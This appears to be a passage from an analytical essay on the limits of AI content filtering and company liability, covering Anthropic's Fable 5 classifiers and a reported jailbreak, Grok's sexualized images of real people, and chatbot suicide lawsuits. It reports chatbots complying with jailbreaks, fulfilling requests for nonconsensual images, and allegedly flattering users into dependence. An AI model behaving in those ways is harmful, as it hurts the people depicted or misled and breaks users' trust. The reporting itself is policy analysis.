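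With Fable 5, Anthropic tried to offer similar abilities to everyone. From its release on June 9, classifiers diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In early data, more than 95% of sessions had no diversions. Masnick, who was trying the model himself, reported concerns about how often it diverted "perfectly normal queries." Both can be true, because even a few percent of sessions on a popular service affects many people.

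The filters had done very well in testing. One outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-prompt requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Two days after the release, Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, called administration officials to share a report on a new jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called.

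On June 12 the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't verify its customers' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone.

People disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Sources told Axios that this posed a national security threat. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, examined the report and argued that Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk (Kahn, 2026). The filter had clearly failed to block something it was set to block, but Masnick expects reasonable people to differ on questions like whether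 the output was harmful.

In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company objected that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. This resembles Masnick's complaint about holding platforms to a standard that nobody can meet. Anthropic later proposed a more useful standard, which would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

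- how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone could find it

Masnick's own response, on June 15, was mostly about politics. He wrote that the government had acted with "zero due process," and he mocked venture capitalists who had warned that President Biden would shut down powerful AI models and then cheered when President Trump did it. He had little sympathy for Anthropic either, because it had been asking the government to regulate AI. A follow-up, Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, extended the criticism to the government's limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without mentioning the theorem. Schneier on Security argued, more practically, that removing one model does little when AI capabilities are rising generally.

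The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak was minor, its users now faced more wrongful blocks for very little extra safety.

A company that can't build a perfect filter can still withhold a model until it judges the filter good enough. In April, Anthropic limited its first Mythos model to selected organizations. It hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone, but only once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. By June it judged the safeguards ready, although they still blocked some harmless requests. Anthropic explained in August that waiting for more precise biology filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Outsiders would need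 to see error rates to judge whether Anthropic had met its own condition.

### The Grok images

In December 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had built into the social network X, began producing sexualized images of real people. Users could give it a photograph of a woman and ask it to show her in a transparent bikini. If they did this in a reply to her own post, the picture would appear there publicly. Some users asked for images of underage actresses.

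Estimates of the scale vary widely. *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability* (DiResta and Szóka, 2026) reports that some researchers put requests at 6,700 an hour during a spike. *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Reuters journalists counted 102 attempts to put people in bikinis in ten minutes, or about 610 an hour, and that Grok complied with roughly one in five. Neither figure gives a reliable total for the whole episode, because the first describes a spike and the second comes from a very short sample.

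AI Forensics, a French nonprofit, estimated that 53% of the images Grok generated showed people in minimal clothing, and that 81% of those people presented as women. It also estimated that 2% of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Age is hard to judge from a picture, and minimal clothing doesn't prove that the person objected. Still, the estimates suggest that people often used the feature to make sexualized images, whereas the failures in Anthropic's tests were rare.

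Musk blamed "adversarial hacking" for unexpected results, but many users had simply asked for the images. xAI also had reason to expect such requests. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Hendrix that workers training the chatbot had described to Business Insider, months earlier, many requests for sexual images of children. X's rules already banned such images and sexual images of adults made without their consent.

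Musk's companies first restricted image generation on X to paying users and did not add technical guardrails until two weeks after the controversy began. DiResta and Szóka contrast this with Google, which turned off image generation in its Gemini model until it could fix a much less harmful problem, pictures of Black and Asian Nazis.

Some failures would probably have occurred anyway. Pfefferkorn said that fully preventing such images is no "slam dunk," because models sometimes produce explicit material that nobody requested. Testing is also legally risky in the United States, since prompting a model for sexual images of children may be a crime. Some users reported that they could still make sexualized images after the guardrails were in place.

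Those later failures may have been unavoidable, but xAI could have prevented most of the earlier ones by switching off edits to photographs of real people on the first day, although this would also have blocked some harmless edits. Grok refused or failed to carry out about four in five requests in the Reuters sample, which suggests that it may have had some safeguards, but they were plainly inadequate. Under Masnick's theorem, even a company that tries hard will make many mistakes at scale. That doesn't excuse leaving a feature on for two weeks while it fulfills simple requests for images that the company's own rules forbid.

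## Should AI companies be liable for the harms they fail to prevent?

xAI could have stopped most of the Grok images by switching off one feature, but some harmful outputs will get past any filter. Whether a company should pay for those depends on what the law asks of it. Under a duty of reasonable care, a plaintiff has to show negligence, meaning that the company skipped a precaution a sensible company would have taken. A duty to prevent harm is much stricter, because the company would owe damages after every failure, however careful it had been. Recent American laws and lawsuits over chatbots contain both ideas, along with claims that are really about honest advertising.

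### What the laws and lawsuits demand

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers "companion chatbots," which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. A company may not offer one unless it maintains and publishes a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

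The law mainly requires companies to have a protocol, so a user's death wouldn't by itself prove a violation. A lawyer could still argue that a failed protocol was never adequate, and the law still allows other kinds of lawsuits. From July 2027, companies must also report how many crisis referrals they made each year, but they won't have to report whether the referrals helped anyone.

New York's Senate Bill 7263 would go further. An early version, analyzed in Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, barred chatbots from giving "substantive" advice that only a licensed professional may give. Anyone harmed could sue for damages, and a company could not escape liability by telling users that the chatbot wasn't human. That comes close to a duty to prevent harm, although courts would have to decide whether a company "permits" an answer it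 tried to block. The Senate amended the bill in May 2026 and sent it to the Rules Committee in June, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025).

The best-known private suit concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for negligence and for selling a defective product. They sought damages and a court order requiring age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about suicide or self-harm methods. By December 2026, the San Francisco courts were handling 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026).

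In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* describes ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and strict liability. In September, the state asked for a temporary order to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026).

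Eight more states sued on October 14. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that these suits rest mostly on consumer protection law. The states allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't and designed it unfairly, for example by making it flatter users until they depended on it. Arkansas also alleges negligence and defective design. The states want civil penalties, deletion of data, and orders that could halt testing of advanced AI until OpenAI adds specific safeguards.

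*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it had built strong protections for young users and that "no system can be perfect." This is a reasonable response to a demand for perfect prevention, but a poor one to a charge of deception, because impossibility arguments make an unqualified promise of safety harder to defend. If no company can stop every harmful answer, a company that tells parents its chatbot is safe should also tell them how safe it is.

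OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, replied that "we refuse to accept that," according to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026). Taken literally, her reply was a demand for zero harm. Her lawsuit requires much less, because a court can find that a company misled consumers without deciding how many failures are acceptable.

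### The argument for less liability

The legal scholar Jess Miers and the law student Ray Yeh argue that these pressures could make chatbots more dangerous. They wrote *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* in response to the California law and the New York bill. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* endorses and extends their argument, and Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* defends a similar position against the comedian John Oliver. Neither Techdirt article mentions Masnick's theorem, though the second calls suicide "an extraordinarily hard content moderation problem."

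Opponents of liability argue that a chatbot company can't reliably predict which users will die by suicide. According to Techdirt, about half of those who die by suicide had told a doctor in the last month or so of their lives that they didn't intend to, and specialists admit that they often can't tell who will die. If a company may be liable for any conversation that someone later links to a death, it will protect itself in all of them. The easiest way is to recite the number of the US crisis line, 988, or end the conversation at any hint of distress.

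Pushing users toward a hotline early can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Miers and Yeh write that it makes some people feel ashamed or more hopeless, and frustrates those who already know about the hotline. Ending the conversation can have the same effect. Prevention training generally teaches people to build trust before suggesting help. A company that expects to be sued over these conversations also has less reason to invest in handling them well, and users may move to services with less oversight.

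One of the San Francisco cases shows how hard it can be to predict harm. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, discussed philosophy with ChatGPT. His father told KQED, for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, and that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that a person of his character would suffer. A filter that flagged every teenager who discussed Aristotle would be useless. The argument that companies can't predict harm is much weaker in Raine's case if, as his parents allege in their complaint, OpenAI's own software had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm.

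There is little direct evidence that liability is making companies fall back on hotline scripts, though the claim is plausible, and the Raines did ask a court to make ChatGPT end some conversations. Techdirt itself says that new legislation doesn't seem to have stopped Google and OpenAI from improving their models. It cites a survey that found many mainstream chatbots had become notably better at recognizing suicidal intent. These improvements came without a liability shield, and the threat of lawsuits may even have helped.

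The two Techdirt articles are also partly inconsistent. One says that companies will refuse to talk because refusing is legally safe. The other warns that a refusal, or a generic referral, could itself lead to a lawsuit. If both choices are equally risky, liability gives a company no reason to prefer silence. A reply in the second article's comments, which appears to come from its author, concedes that a company would probably win such a case, but adds that a weak claim that survives an early motion to dismiss can still force a company, especially a small one, to settle. That is a good reason to let judges dismiss weak claims sooner, but it doesn't justify blocking strong ones.

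### The scale of the benefit and the harm

Miers and Yeh say that over a million people a week use general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Even if 99.9% of them get an acceptable answer, Masnick's arithmetic leaves 1,000 bad answers a week, or 52,000 a year. Most bad answers will do no lasting damage, but over a year a few may contribute to a death. If companies had a duty to prevent every harm, even one with an excellent record would still face lawsuits.

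The company's incentives are also lopsided. It pays damages when a court finds that its chatbot contributed to a death, but it earns nothing when the chatbot prevents one. A company that weighs only its own costs could therefore withdraw a service that prevents more deaths than it contributes to. This is an economic reason to be careful with strict liability, but the argument depends on chatbots doing a lot of good.

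There is suggestive evidence that chatbots help some people avoid suicide. Miers and Yeh cite a survey of more than 1,000 users of Replika, a chatbot with some features drawn from cognitive behavioral therapy. Most described it as a friend or confidant, and 30 people, or about 3%, said it had helped them avoid suicide. Techdirt acknowledges that the data are a few years old and self-reported. The survey also lacked a comparison group, so nobody can tell how many of the 30 would have found other help. People who had died couldn't answer it, and people who had quit after a bad experience were probably less likely to. The survey therefore doesn't show whether Replika prevented more deaths than it contributed to. But lawmakers who hear only about the deaths won't take into account the people who say Replika helped them.

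Miers and Yeh also cite a study of people aged 12 to 21, in which 13% had used chatbots for mental health advice and more than 92% of those said it was helpful. The 92% figure measures satisfaction, so a chatbot that agreed with everything a troubled teenager said might also score well. The states are suing partly over this kind of flattery.

### Stratton Oakmont and the shield

Techdirt takes its model for reform from the early internet. In 1994 the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont sued Prodigy, an online service, because an anonymous user of one of its bulletin boards had accused the firm of fraud. Prodigy had content guidelines and used software to screen for offensive language. In 1995 a New York court held that this control made Prodigy a publisher, which could be liable for users' posts as a newspaper is for the letters it prints. Four years earlier, a federal court had ruled in favor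 of CompuServe, a competitor that didn't review what appeared on the forum at issue. Under these two rulings, a service was safest if it moderated nothing.

Congress removed this incentive in 1996 with Section 230. One part stops courts from treating a service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Another protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Prodigy could then screen posts without becoming responsible for the ones it missed.

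Techdirt calls for a "targeted liability shield" for AI companies that provide mental health support, so that they can build better ways to detect suicide risk and hand people over to human professionals. Miers and Yeh more cautiously ask lawmakers to consider shields like those in Section 230. None of the three articles drafts the terms of such a shield, though Techdirt says it could coexist with rules against chatbots posing as licensed therapists.

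Part of the comparison with Prodigy is sound. OpenAI's software flagged Raine's messages, and his parents could use those flags against the company. An AI company that never looked for signs of distress would have no such record, so its lawyers might prefer that it didn't look. Negligence law reduces this problem, because a court can find that a sensible company would have looked. A narrow legal shield could also help, by preventing plaintiffs from using the mere existence of a safety system as evidence of fault.

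Section 230 protects a service from liability for other people's words, but a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own product. The accusation against Stratton Oakmont was written by a Prodigy user. If a chatbot tells a teenager that two drugs are safe to combine, as parents cited in Iowa's complaint say ChatGPT told their son, there is no other author to sue.

### The case for liability

A German court has treated the output of Google's AI as the company's own speech. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. Glyn Moody reported on Techdirt in July 2026 that the Regional Court of Munich had issued a temporary injunction against Google. The court reasoned that these claims were Google's "own statements" because they appeared in none of the linked sources. It also rejected Google's argument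 that users could check the results.

Google said it would appeal, and a temporary order from a regional court in Germany doesn't bind American judges. The publishers had also warned Google, which didn't respond appropriately, so the case is weak support for making companies pay for errors they don't know about. But the court's reasoning is hard to rebut, because a company that chooses to replace a list of links with its own confidently worded summary takes on more responsibility for what the summary says.

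Moody points out that no company can make AI answers 100% correct, and that some companies might leave any country that adopts the Munich rule. Bruce Schneier, a security expert whom Moody quotes, is content with that result. He thinks the law has no obligation to accommodate fundamentally untrustworthy systems, and that a company that won't stand by what its AI says doesn't deserve customers.

Product liability law has long dealt with unavoidable mistakes. If one soda bottle in a million explodes, American courts generally make the manufacturer pay, even if no inspection would have found the flaw. The manufacturer can spread the cost over all its customers, whereas the person who loses an eye can't. At a large enough scale, some injuries are certain, and on this view the company should budget for them. If it can't afford to pay for the injuries, the product may be doing more harm than its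 price reflects, and the company should perhaps not sell it.

The bottle rule is hard to apply to a chatbot's bad advice. Courts can compare an exploding bottle with the one the manufacturer meant to make, but people disagree about what a chatbot should say to someone in despair. When a plaintiff challenges a product's design, many American courts ask whether a safer, practical design was available. Under that test, even "strict" liability usually wouldn't make OpenAI pay for every death that followed a conversation, and the Raines would have to show what a better ChatGPT would have done.

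Another weakness of a broad shield is that it protects careless companies as well as careful ones. A commenter on Techdirt noted that Section 230 doesn't require social media companies to provide any guardrails. An equivalent law for AI might cover both a company that consulted specialists and tested its model for months and one that did neither. Grok produced thousands of sexualized images while xAI left the feature on, so it would be strange to assume that every AI company will take precautions without being required to.

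### When to alert the police

In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June over violent content, and its staff had considered telling the police. The company decided against it because the messages didn't meet its standard for a report, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. It later loosened the standard and said it would now report such an account.

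The decision looks terrible after the killings, but OpenAI had to set a rule for all its users without knowing which of them would act. Suppose a service has 100 million users, ten of whom will commit an attack, and its system wrongly reports one in every 100,000 harmless users. It would report about 1,000 harmless people to the police to catch at most ten dangerous ones. Some of the 1,000 would be novelists or angry teenagers, and an armed police visit can itself cause harm.

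Some users will also stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect to be reported to the police, and the company will then have fewer warnings to act on. Techdirt quotes someone who said that ChatGPT had saved their life because they could admit to being suicidal without anyone calling the police. A company could reasonably set a lower threshold for reporting threats against other people than for reporting users who may harm themselves. Users at risk of self-harm are often looking for help, and a police officer may not be the best person to give it.

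In the Tarasoff case of 1976, California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who believes, or should believe, that a patient is dangerous must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The therapists' side had argued that nobody can predict violence accurately, but the court required only the skill and care that therapists ordinarily show, not perfect predictions. Under a similar rule for AI companies, a jury could decide whether OpenAI's staff judged the account sensibly given what they knew in June. To decide fairly, the jury would need to know how many other accounts had looked just as alarming but led to no harm.

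### What a negligence standard would settle

A negligence standard would, in principle, address the main concern of Techdirt and of Miers and Yeh. A company wouldn't have to pay just because a user died after a conversation with its model. It could defend itself by showing that it had tested the model, acted on clear warnings and fixed known faults. A company that had done none of this would probably lose.

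Judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for such cases in 1947. Under it, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose cost (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by its size (L). Suppose that paying trained reviewers to read the most worrying conversations would cost $5 million a year and prevent two deaths. If the law values each life at $10 million, the review would prevent $20 million of harm, and a company that skipped it would be negligent.

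Hotline scripts are harder to assess this way. They cost almost no money, but B should also include the harm to people who feel dismissed and stop asking for help, which nobody has measured well. Even with good figures, a jury might undercount B because it would be considering one person who died and would not see any of the people the chatbot had helped.

Causation would also remain difficult to prove. Techdirt notes that the people in the current suicide cases showed warning signs before they used a chatbot, and that Raine had reportedly sought help elsewhere first. OpenAI could still be liable, because a product can make an existing danger worse, but two juries could hear similar evidence and disagree. The claims by Florida and the other eight states will proceed in nine state courts (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), so companies may wait years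 for a consistent answer about what reasonable care requires.

Lawmakers could speed this up with a conditional liability shield. A company that followed tested practices and published its error rates would be protected from suits over deaths it had no good way to foresee. It would lose that protection if it ignored its own warnings, or if its chatbot encouraged suicide or explained methods of suicide. Techdirt agrees that people can reasonably expect chatbots to avoid both, although determined users will sometimes get around the safeguards.

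Choosing the practices would be the hard part. Lawmakers who wrote them into a statute too early could lock in the responses that Techdirt fears. California's law already requires a hotline referral whenever a user expresses suicidal thoughts. A regulator that could revise the practices as evidence came in would do better, but it would need companies to measure what happens to users after a referral.
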